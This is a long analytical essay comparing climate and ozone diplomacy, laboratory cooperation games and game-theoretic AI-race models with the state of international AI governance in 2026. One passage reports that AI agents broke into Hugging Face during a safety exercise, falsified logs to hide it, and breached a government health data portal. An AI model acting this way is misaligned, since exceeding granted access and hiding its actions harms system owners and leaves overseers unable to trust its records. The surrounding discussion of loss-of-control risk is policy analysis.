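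Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of *w* chips, and the group is somewhere inside that range. One more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/*w*, which is worth 15/*w* euros to the player who buys it, and that player also gets the usual €0.05. An expensive chip costs €1, so it is worth buying if

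15/*w* + 0.05 ≥ 1

This holds as long as *w*, the width of the range, is no more than 15.8 chips. Players should therefore cooperate when the range is 10 chips wide and stop cooperating when it is 20.

| Possible thresholds | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
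| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 game each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. As predicted, cooperation broke down when the range widened from 10 chips to 20. The first and last rows match the 2012 experiment's results so closely that they probably come from the same groups, so they do not count as a replication.

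The change came when uncertainty grew from about 3% to about 7% either side of 150. The critical width depends on the size of the loss, so this result doesn't mean that scientists must locate a real threshold that precisely before governments will act. If players stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the critical width would be 158 chips by the same formula, and even the 100–200 range would leave them with good reason to cooperate. People facing an extreme catastrophe might therefore tolerate much more uncertainty about where it begins, but no laboratory can impose a loss on that scale.

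*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether a warning midway through a game can rescue cooperation. Its 240 participants in Australia played a ten-round game much like Milinski's, with pledges, and lost 90% of their remaining money if they missed the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of them unexpectedly learned a narrower range.

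| What the group knew in the second half | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| Between $108 and $132 | 61% |
| Between $84 and $156 | 38% |
| Between $0 and $240 | 42% |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions, but the increase in the chance of success from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups with that warning gave the $132 that would have made them safe, though splitting $132 equally would have cost each player just $2 more than splitting $120.

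Hurlstone and colleagues describe both their own narrow range and Barrett and Dannenberg's 145–155 range as uncertainty of 10%. But the Hurlstone range extends 10% either side of its midpoint, while the 145–155 range extends only about 3%. Players in Australia therefore responded to a warning that was less precise, relative to the threshold, than the 140–160 range at which the German students had stopped cooperating. The penalties in the two games work differently, so there is no reason to expect cooperation to break down at the same level of uncertainty in both.

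They also suggest that uncertainty does less harm in a repeated game, since their groups had a 42% chance of success under the widest range and Barrett and Dannenberg's had almost none. A simpler explanation is that the threshold in their game could be as low as $0, so every dollar contributed reduced the risk, while Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold was at least 100 chips, so the first 100 chips did not reduce it.

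In all of these games, players knew that every value in the range was equally likely, but governments do not know the probabilities they face. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) found that not knowing the probabilities made cooperation among players even worse.

Because their players had pledged too little and then given less than they pledged, Barrett and Dannenberg also warned in 2012 that countries might miss their 2020 pledges under the Copenhagen Accord. UNEP reported in 2019 that the G20 countries, which produce most of the world's emissions, were together on track to meet those pledges, though it called the pledges limited. The players had made large promises that they could break without penalty, whereas many governments promised little more than they expected to do anyway.

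### Costs now, benefits for someone else later

Players in these games receive the benefits of cooperation within minutes. *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet, 2013) describes an experiment in which Jacquet, Milinski and others delayed those benefits. Groups of six tried to collect €120, and each player in a successful group would earn an extra €45. In one version, players would receive the €45 the next day, and in another, seven weeks later. In a third, the researchers would instead spend the money on planting oak trees, which would benefit the climate decades later.

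None of the 11 groups in the oak-tree version reached the target, though one collected €116. This is weaker evidence about delay than it seems, because that version also gave the reward to other people. A selfish player would have had no reason to contribute even if the benefits had been immediate. The seven-week version changed only the timing, and it reduced cooperation much less.

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues designed a game about leaving resources for later players. Five players, called a generation, share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next five players. If they take more, it is gone for good. After each generation, there is an 80% chance that another will follow.

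Although 68% of players took no more than their fair share of 10 units, only four of the 18 pools that could have passed to a second generation did so, and none lasted to the fourth generation. When each generation instead voted on how much to take, and every player received the median vote (the middle one of the five), all 20 pools survived to the end of the game.

Arithmetic explains most of the difference. Suppose every player wants either 10 units or 20, and 68% want 10. Without a vote, the pool survives only if all five players want 10, which happens about 15% of the time. With a vote, three are enough, and the chance rises to 81%. Voting also raised the share who chose 10 or less to 88%, probably because nobody had to fear that others would take more. At that rate, a majority for 10 or less forms about 99% of the time.

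The vote worked only when it bound everyone. In another version, three players voted and the other two took as much as they liked, and most pools soon ran out. Hauser and colleagues compare this to the Kyoto Protocol, which bound only some of the large emitters. The ozone treaty comes closer to a binding vote, because a two-thirds majority can tighten limits for every party. But players in a laboratory cannot refuse the experimenter's rules, while a state can decline to join a treaty or leave it, so the experiment does not show how to get states to accept a binding vote.

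Weaker measures also help somewhat. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020), players could punish others in their own generation, which partly sustained cooperation over several generations. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), players left more of the resource when they had a 50% chance of inheriting it themselves. The effect disappeared when they heard recorded chatter, an odd result that needs repeating before anyone relies on it. *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Hurlstone, Price and colleagues) found that people gave more to later generations after a prompt about the legacy they wanted to leave.

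### From students to governments

Because researchers assign groups at random and change one feature at a time, these experiments are good evidence that the feature matters under the rules of the game. Martin and colleagues, whose review has not yet been peer reviewed, think that threshold games fit treaty negotiations fairly well, but they also found large differences between the games and climate policy. In most of the games, players start with no history of cooperation or conflict, know exactly what each choice will earn them, and cooperate by giving money rather than by giving up something harmful. They also cite two studies which found that people's behavior in a game may be a poor guide to how much they donate to buy carbon credits.

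The games are a weaker guide to how governments behave. A player decides what to do with their own money and bears the loss, whereas a minister decides on behalf of companies and voters who stand to gain or lose different amounts, and may leave office before the damage arrives. The games therefore leave out the domestic conflict that Aklin and Mildenberger consider the main obstacle to climate policy. They also leave out military rivalry, because a player who contributes too much loses a few euros but has no reason to fear what the others will do with their advantage. An experiment can show that uncertainty about a threshold reduces cooperation among students, but not whether that uncertainty matters more to governments than lobbying or fear of a rival.

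Few of the players had policy experience. Of the 165 studies in the review, 92 used only students, while 21 recruited people with a closer connection to the subject, such as climate policymakers or residents of affected communities. One study, conducted in a network of UN youth associations, found that ambitious but non-binding default contributions can help groups reach a target.

In the best-known study of experienced officials, Brad LeVeck and colleagues had 102 American policy and business leaders play the ultimatum game in 2014. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. The leaders, who averaged 21 years of experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy, rejected low offers more often than students or members of the public did. Real negotiators may therefore be even less willing than the poor players in Tavoni and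 colleagues' game to accept a deal they consider unfair, though dividing a gift is a different problem from sharing the cost of avoiding a disaster.

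## How the record is used in arguments about AI, and what states have agreed so far

Writers on AI governance draw conflicting lessons from the history of climate talks. Some predict from it that states will fail to agree on AI, while others see in it a reason to hurry or institutions to copy. A fourth group cites disasters such as Chernobyl and expects agreement only after something has gone badly wrong.

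### Climate as a forecast of failure

Simon Chesterman's argument in Just Security has roughly these steps:

1. AI does not respect borders, so no country can control its dangers alone.
2. States would therefore have to act together.
3. States act together badly on problems of this kind, and climate is the clearest example.
4. Meaningful control of AI is therefore unlikely unless incentives change or a crisis forces states to act.

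Chesterman's third step relies on the harshest measure of climate policy, whether the problem went away. The ozone treaty, which he does not discuss, does well on that measure. With ozone included, the record shows that states often fail at such problems, which is a weaker premise than he needs.

His other two obstacles do not depend on climate. One is the power of companies. In 2022, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford University's AI index tracked, yet international organisations give companies little role. The other is governments' fear that strict rules would push innovation abroad. The equivalent fear in climate policy is carbon leakage, and Naegele and Zaklan found no evidence of it under the EU's carbon market, which is mildly reassuring. But a strict limit on AI would give companies more reason to move than cheap carbon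 permits did.

In Chesterman's summary, those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. This fits forests better than climate. Brazil's government could stop the clearing of its forests, while the foreigners who wanted it stopped could only offer money or refuse to buy soy. Norway's payments to Guyana suggest that outsiders can sometimes buy influence, at least over a small country.

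*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, reaches a similar forecast by looking at AI directly. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept outside inspection of its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or its training methods. These claims are more useful than a base rate drawn from climate because they concern particular governments and a particular kind of agreement, and events can prove them wrong. They apply mainly to enforceable limits. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that states can cooperate in narrow areas, so a modest deal between the two countries would not refute them.

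### Climate as a reason to hurry

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Guardian in October 2023 that the world had taken too long to respond to climate change. "We can't afford the same delay with AI," he said.

Perlo notes that governments began climate talks before scientists had reached a strong consensus, and still needed 21 conferences to produce the Paris Agreement, which leaves emission cuts voluntary. AI is developing much faster than the climate is warming, so he concludes that governments should begin serious discussions on binding AI agreements at once, and perhaps draft text that they could use when the dangers become concrete.

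Drafting was not the slow part of the climate talks, whose length Perlo relies on. At the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, governments agreed to negotiate stronger commitments, and they finished the Kyoto Protocol two years later. The ozone negotiators also needed about two years to get from a general convention in 1985 to the limits agreed in Montreal. Kyoto ran into trouble because of opposition in Washington. In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones, and that December negotiators agreed on such a treaty. An earlier start would have given them more time to draft but would not have changed the Senate's position. Perlo himself blames the negotiators for misjudging what American politicians would ratify.

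The binding agreements he prefers can also leave out the countries that matter most. Kyoto's binding targets did not cover the two largest emitters, while nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, which let each set its own target. A binding AI treaty without the United States or China would do little about the most advanced models. Perlo's more modest suggestion, to prepare a text in advance, avoids this problem. It requires little and would be valuable if reluctant governments later changed their minds.

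So far, governments have not followed his main advice. At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the United States, China and more than 20 other governments signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies. The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, where Perlo found the mood distinctly hostile to regulation. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, did not open negotiations on binding limits either.

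### Climate institutions as models

The IPCC is the institution people most often want to copy. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for an AI equivalent in the Financial Times in October 2023. Hassabis proposed the same first step in his Guardian interview. Supporters argue that governments need a shared account of the facts before they can agree on limits, and that the IPCC has supplied one for climate.

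The UN has since set up something similar. In August 2025, the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts report on the evidence without prescribing policy. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the two bodies can do much more than inform, because the UN generally cannot override its members and lacks the speed and technical skill to keep up with AI.

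Emissions rose through three decades of IPCC reports, so shared facts are not enough. A panel might still make a difference if it can show where the danger begins. In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory games, players cooperated when they knew this threshold and stopped when the range of possible thresholds widened. If governments behave the same way, scientists would help more by identifying which abilities make an AI system dangerous than by repeating that the risk is serious.

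The ozone treaty's technical panels may be a better model for an AI panel than the IPCC, because engineers from the affected companies sat on them. Including company engineers would partly answer Chesterman's complaint that companies are left out, and it would bring in the people with the most information. Wilkinson and colleagues note that AI companies still do most technical evaluations of their own models and have commercial reasons to keep the results private. But the ozone engineers were working towards legal deadlines, which gave their employers a reason to share what they learned. An AI panel would lack that advantage unless governments first agreed on a limit.

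Another idea is to start with a framework convention, in which states agree on general aims and leave specific duties for later. This worked quickly for ozone and slowly for climate, so the format alone does not explain either result. States have already written one for AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must ensure that public bodies' use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They can choose how to deal with private companies, and they don't have to apply the convention to national security. It does not limit how powerful a model may be. The United States and Britain signed it on the first day, but signing alone does not oblige them to carry it out. China took no part in the negotiations.

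Others propose a system of voluntary pledges, as in Harvard International Review's essay on an AI version of the Paris Agreement. The companies' promises in Seoul already work much like national climate pledges, because each company decides which risks are intolerable and what it will do about them. The experience of Paris suggests that such a system would attract many members, but most would promise little beyond what they already planned. Supporters can answer, as they do for Paris, that pledges make stricter rules easier later, though nobody has measured that effect for climate.

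### Agreement after a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think that rapid progress towards an agreement on AI may have to wait for a disaster, such as a financial collapse caused by AI, the misuse of autonomous weapons or the loss of control over a system. In ordinary times, they argue, the governments and companies able to block an agreement benefit from blocking it. A sudden and visible shock makes it harder to do nothing, gives a few officials or experts unusual authority, and weakens the opposition. The opportunity soon passes, and governments that already have institutions, expertise and draft rules can use it well, while others have to improvise.

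They therefore want states to prepare now. Their recommendations include ready-made treaty texts with agreed red lines, official emergency roles for AI safety institutes, ways to shut down a dangerous model, and private channels between rival governments.

This argument relies on other problems more than on climate. The main examples are the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which led to treaties on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter rules for banks. Other examples are WannaCry, a 2017 attack with malicious software that locked computers around the world, and the disjointed response to COVID-19, which is treated as a warning. Chesterman similarly argues that governments negotiated the International Atomic Energy Agency while people were still suffering the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that AI has caused nothing comparable.

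These examples show that a crisis can lead to agreement, but not how often it does. Chernobyl and the banking crisis come to mind partly because they led to new rules. An estimate of how often this happens would also have to count the disasters after which governments did nothing. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist, and climate change provides many of them. After decades of floods, fires and heatwaves, governments have not agreed on a binding limit on fossil fuels, perhaps because each disaster hurts only some countries and scientists can rarely attribute one entirely to emissions.

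The ozone case only partly fits the argument. Governments agreed to the first limits on CFCs before anyone had shown what caused the ozone hole, so they did not need an undeniable disaster to act. The full phase-out did follow stronger evidence of harm, and governments could then move quickly because they already had a treaty to tighten, which supports the advice to prepare.

Agreements that governments reach after a shock may also be shallow. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that required states to notify one another of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The convention helped neighbouring countries protect themselves but did not require any state to close a reactor.

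A recent AI incident may also have led to an agreement. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* adds that the agents falsified logs to hide their activity, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Two months after the break-in, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The timing fits the crisis argument, but the two governments had been discussing AI since at least May, so they might have agreed to the channel anyway.

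### What the existing agreements require

The agreements on AI reached so far mostly commit governments and companies to talk, report or publish.

| Agreement | Participants | What it obliges them to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI summit declarations, from 2023 | Dozens of governments | Nothing legally binding |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish and follow their own safety policies, voluntarily |
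| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when using AI |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | All UN members | Nothing beyond discussion; the panel reports on evidence |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Two governments | Exchange views and set up a channel |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls and an outside auditor, voluntarily |
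| US-China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Two governments | Keep humans involved in military decisions, with no published means of verification |

Only the Council of Europe convention creates legal duties, and none of these agreements would stop a company from training a larger model. They are shallow in Downs and colleagues' terms. Governments at COP31 similarly agreed on funds, guidance and procedures but not on cutting emissions.

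Companies went slightly further in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei and Altman are two of the four company heads who Grace suggested could simply agree to pause. Both accepted more scrutiny, which each company can do without waiting for the others, but neither accepted a limit on development, which would put his company at a disadvantage if the others carried on.

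Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies cannot be taken to court for breaking it, so its value depends on whether the auditors publish what they find and whether customers, investors or the government respond.

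### The United States and China

Since 2025, the main diplomatic progress on advanced AI has come from direct talks between the two countries that lead its development. Unlike the COPs, these talks don't need the consent of nearly 200 states, but either country can still reject the other's proposals.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). On 24 September, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments had just held a first AI dialogue. They made the dialogue official during Xi's state visit to Washington that week. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists AI seventh in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

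The United States and China agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. The Americans called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese promised it "in" November.

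Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects them to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that disables a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks. A government has more reason to report an accident, because a warning may stop the other side from mistaking it for an attack.

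Kyoto's success with emissions accounting is some reason for optimism about reporting, but the illegal production of CFC-11 did not appear in governments' own reports. A channel of this kind would work best for incidents that the reporting government wants the other government to know about.

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described broader aims for the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

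Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers to stop Chinese organisations from getting around export controls by renting computing power abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Such controls may slow China's AI development, but they are one state's attempt to hold back another, and they give China a reason to build its own chips. They also make it harder to argue in Beijing that American proposals for restraint are about safety.

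Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Yet the next day he said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he opposes worldwide rules but would accept rules agreed with China alone. He did not say what the guardrails would require or when the two governments would negotiate them.

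Bessent was more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. In the same interview, he spoke of "major military actions" and operations. A rule for every military decision would affect ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles, but a rule for major operations might not. In the Chinese account carried by Global Times, Xi makes only the more general point about human control.

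In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had already affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 understanding is broader, if Bessent described it accurately. But neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding may require little change, since commanders on both sides have their own reasons to keep control of major operations.

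It is unclear whether officials held the separate session of the dialogue that both governments had promised for November, or whether the presidents' conversation replaced it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's summary of the Shenzhen meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, had said that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He told a panel, in remarks quoted by VOA, that China is behind in AI but near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

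Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They also have tariff cuts to complete and a trade truce to settle there, so they will have to divide their attention between trade and AI.

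## Where AI development resembles climate and forests, and where it does not

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, dismissed the hope of an international treaty on AI safety as fanciful. He pointed to the record of the climate treaties and called climate a "dramatically easier problem". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay that quotes him, argues that he and others have misread the incentives. If Aschenbrenner is right, coordinating on AI will be harder than the climate record suggests, but if the essay is right, it may be easier. Which view fits better depends on the feature of the problem being compared and on the kind of agreement, which here is a verified limit on training.

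### Who has to agree

Nearly 200 governments negotiate over the climate, but a limit on the most advanced AI would mainly need the agreement of the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models only two states because so few places have the necessary computing infrastructure and skilled people. The chip supply is even more concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips.

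Coordination is easier among a few countries because each gets back more of the benefit of its own restraint, but AI differs less from climate in this respect than the number of countries at UN climate summits suggests. China, the United States, India and the EU produce about 60% of fossil CO2, so four parties could achieve a lot on climate too, but they haven't. AI is more unusual in that a handful of companies and factories control its key input, whereas CO2 comes from billions of engines, boilers and power stations.

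The group may not stay small, because developers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing power. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and efficiency triples every year. In four years it will take about 10²⁴, which far more organisations can afford. Proposals for AI treaties therefore usually provide for regular revision of any computing limit (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement between China and the NATO countries, and worries that an outsider could buy chips and build a data centre. The fastest such data centre project so far took about four months. The small number of actors thus improves the chances of an early agreement much more than those of a late one.

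### What a country gains by breaking the agreement

A government that secretly trained a much more capable AI than its rival's might gain the power to defeat that rival, whereas burning more coal than it promised only saves its industries some money. The economic gain from AI is also larger. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that AI could be worth $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year.

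The strength of the military motive depends on whether an early lead would last. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) driven by the expectation that an early lead would last. AGI here means AI that can replace people in most economic and military thinking. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND exercises about the aftermath of an AGI breakthrough, participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response.

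Nobody knows whether these expectations are right. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and the United States has not yet been able to dictate terms to China with a lead of that length. People who expect a decisive lead reply that the next stage will be different, because an AI that can do AI research would help its owner pull further ahead.

A state's incentive to defect from an AI agreement depends as much on the value of winning the race as on the chance of winning it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a state would need odds of about 3 to 1 in its favour for defecting to look rational. That assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe in a race and a prize worth at most 1.5 times what the state would have by cooperating. A state that gets nothing if it loses then needs a 1/(0.9 × 1.5),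 or 74%, chance of winning. But if its leaders think victory is worth five times as much as cooperation, 22% is enough. The reassuring estimate therefore assumes that states care much more about keeping what they have than about gaining more.

Coordinating on AI is harder than coordinating on climate mainly because a government that keeps its word while others cheat has more to lose. Under an AI agreement, that government might be left unable to resist a rival, whereas under a climate agreement it would end up somewhat poorer.

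### When the race endangers the racer

When someone emits CO2 or clears forest, most of the damage falls on others. By contrast, a developer that lost control of a very powerful AI would be among the victims. Developers would also be among the victims of the disasters people usually have in mind when they propose to limit training, though not of every AI harm. For example, a company can profit from a model that helps criminals hurt strangers.

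Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, built a simple game around this point. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI, and a player who builds loses 1. If only one builds, it takes 10 from the other. But if anyone builds, there is some chance of a disaster, in which case both players lose 10 instead. If neither builds, both get 0. Grace works through a 50% chance of disaster. The table adds a lower and a higher chance, and shows a player's expected payoff in each case.

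| Believed chance of disaster | Builds alone | Both build | Only the rival builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | −2 | −10 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | Do whatever the rival does |
| 95% | −10 | −10.5 | −10 | Don't build, whatever the rival does |

If *q* is the chance of disaster, building alone brings 9 − 20*q*, which is better than 0 only when *q* is below 45%. Below 45%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 45% and 90% it is a coordination game, and above 90% neither player has any reason to build.

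Grace says she made up the numbers, and one of them is odd, because it makes extinction no worse for a player than losing to a rival. The worse the disaster, the less likely it has to be for restraint to be worthwhile. If winning is a gain of *W*, disaster is a loss of *D*, and the chance of disaster is *q*, building alone stops being worthwhile once *qD* exceeds (1 − *q*)*W*. By this rule, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* calculates that a 10% chance of disaster is enough to make a mutual pause stable if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more. One reader replied that a leader who expected victory to bring a cure for ageing might value it about as highly as survival, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

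More elaborate models give similar results. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is moderate, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, and if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. The firms care only about profit, so the result doesn't depend on goodwill.

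In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that a larger catastrophe does nothing to deter a race. He assumes that the race has already begun and that the rival will go ahead regardless. Grace's game shows why this assumption matters. If the rival builds and a player would lose *D* in a disaster, the player gets −1 − *qD* by building and −*qD* − 10(1 − *q*) by holding back. The *qD* terms cancel, so the player should build whenever 10(1 − *q*) is more than 1, however large *D* is.

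Tan and Grace are therefore answering different questions. The size of the disaster affects whether both players would prefer to stop, but not whether one should keep going if the other won't stop.

Tan's result also depends on the second player adding no danger. Suppose a disaster has a payoff of −100 and a rival racing alone has a 20% chance of causing one. The second player expects −28 from holding back and −21 from joining the race, so it joins. But if a close race leads both to skip safety tests and the chance rises to 40%, joining brings −41, and holding back is better even though the rival carries on. Grace found something similar in a more detailed model, where a player whose rival neglected safety did best by putting all its effort into safety, because half of that work also protected the rival.

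The player that is behind may be harder to restrain. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader sometimes pauses while the laggard races to overtake it, and both are most likely to race when they are nearly level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency among players in a laboratory. In that game, two players who both took the unsafe option could expect a payoff of 68 each before allowing for the risk of losing everything, compared with 59 if both played safe. Playing safe was therefore better for both once that risk passed about 13%, but the unsafe option still had a higher payoff in every round.

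Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to go to war to prevent it, and the builder has more to fear from losing control of it. They call this a trust dilemma. Grace points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that the speed at which companies are now building AI does not refute this, since cities may compete to drag the largest wooden horse through their gates without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

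Whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what leaders believe about the danger. A government convinced that its own AI project would probably kill its citizens gains by stopping it. Beliefs about climate change don't alter incentives as much, because even a government that expects terrible warming gains little from cutting its own emissions. Roussel and colleagues, whose paper has not yet been peer reviewed, think that leaders are generally not yet convinced that AI is this dangerous and that there is currently little room for a moratorium.

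### A game with a last round

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, gives the fullest version of the claim that AI is the harder problem. It argues that overfishing and climate change begin as prisoner's dilemmas but become coordination games as the damage grows. Countries deal with each other repeatedly, everyone can see what is happening, and cheating gains a country less as the fish stock shrinks. The post argues that none of this applies to AGI, because whoever builds it first may keep the advantage for good, and a country that discovers too late that its rival has succeeded has no way to retaliate.

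It is doubtful that repeated negotiations and mounting damage helped the climate as much as the post supposes. Governments have met every year for three decades while the damage became obvious, yet fossil emissions are still about two-thirds higher than in 1992. Cheaper technology did more to change countries' incentives than either the meetings or the damage. If AI development lacks repeated rounds of negotiation, that may therefore be less of a disadvantage than the post suggests.

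The AI half is partly right, and Abraham and colleagues show how far. In their model, two countries choose their speed in each round, and the game ends when AGI arrives. Suppose a country that speeds up alone adds 20 to its expected prize, but the extra risk is a loss of 10 to each country. If AGI were certain to arrive in the next round, both would speed up. Now suppose that, until AGI arrives, each country earns 3 a round if both go slowly, 2 if both speed up, and 4 if it speeds up alone. They agree to go slowly, and to speed up permanently if either breaks the agreement.

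| Chance that AGI arrives in a given round | Result of breaking the agreement |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 15 worse than keeping it |
| 50% | The same |
| 80% | About 6 better |

With these numbers, the threat of future punishment keeps the players restrained as long as AGI seems more likely than not to be at least one round away. An agreement is therefore easiest to keep while AGI seems distant, but that is also when governments see the least need for one.

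In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike both worsen the rivalry between the United States and China. Cooperation becomes possible in his model only when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. The blog post ends by similarly conceding that the winner benefits from cheating only if it can control what it has built, and that racing makes such control less likely.

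### Substitutes, and who would lose

Solar panels let a country cut emissions without giving up electricity, and AI has a partial equivalent. Under a limit on training, hospitals and businesses could keep using existing models, and Finke expects better data and algorithms to keep improving those models' performance. Much of the commercial benefit would therefore remain. But a government that wants to keep a military lead over a rival has no such alternative.

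A reliable method for making powerful AI safe would be closer to the refrigerants that replaced CFCs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain. But under one natural assumption about risk, racing remains a possible outcome even when safety research advances almost as fast as the maximum possible pace of AI progress. Two rivals may therefore still need an agreement even with better safety research, whereas cheap solar power leads countries to cut emissions without one.

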